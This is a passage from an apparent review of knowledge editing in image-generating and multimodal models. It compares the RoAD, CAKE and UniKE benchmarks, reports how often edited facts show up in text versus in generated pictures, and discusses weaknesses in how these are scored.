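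MPE scores best on every kind of prompt except those whose results should stay the same, where the unedited model does better. It achieves this without the image generator learning anything. The tests measure whether the right person appears, which is enough for someone using the system but is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

Neither RoAD nor CAKE has a category for facts that follow from an edit, such as who the president's spouse is. The UniKE benchmark, from *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It has 2,971 edits and covers models that generate both text and images. Some edits change an attribute, such as the color of apples. The test prompts for these start with the object alone, then move to realistic settings, scenes with several objects, and finally products that should inherit the attribute, which for blue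 apples might be apple sauce.

Gao and colleagues edited the language part of three such models and used a vision-language model to judge whether the pictures reflected the new facts. The best combination of model and editing method gave the new answer in text for 76.3% of edits but showed it in only 18.5% of pictures. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the text test checks only the first token of the answer. The benchmark's filters also check whether a picture could show the new fact, but not whether the model being tested can draw it. Orgad and colleagues did check this for TIMED.

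In a second experiment, the edited model first wrote out facts about the subject, and the image generator received that text with the prompt. For Ovis-U1, the share of correct pictures rose from 9.7% to 28.3% with the same edit. The edited fact was therefore available to the model in many cases where it had not affected the picture. Even with the added text, accuracy on attributes was 35% to 40% lower in the later stages, which include the products that should inherit the change, than on the simplest prompts.
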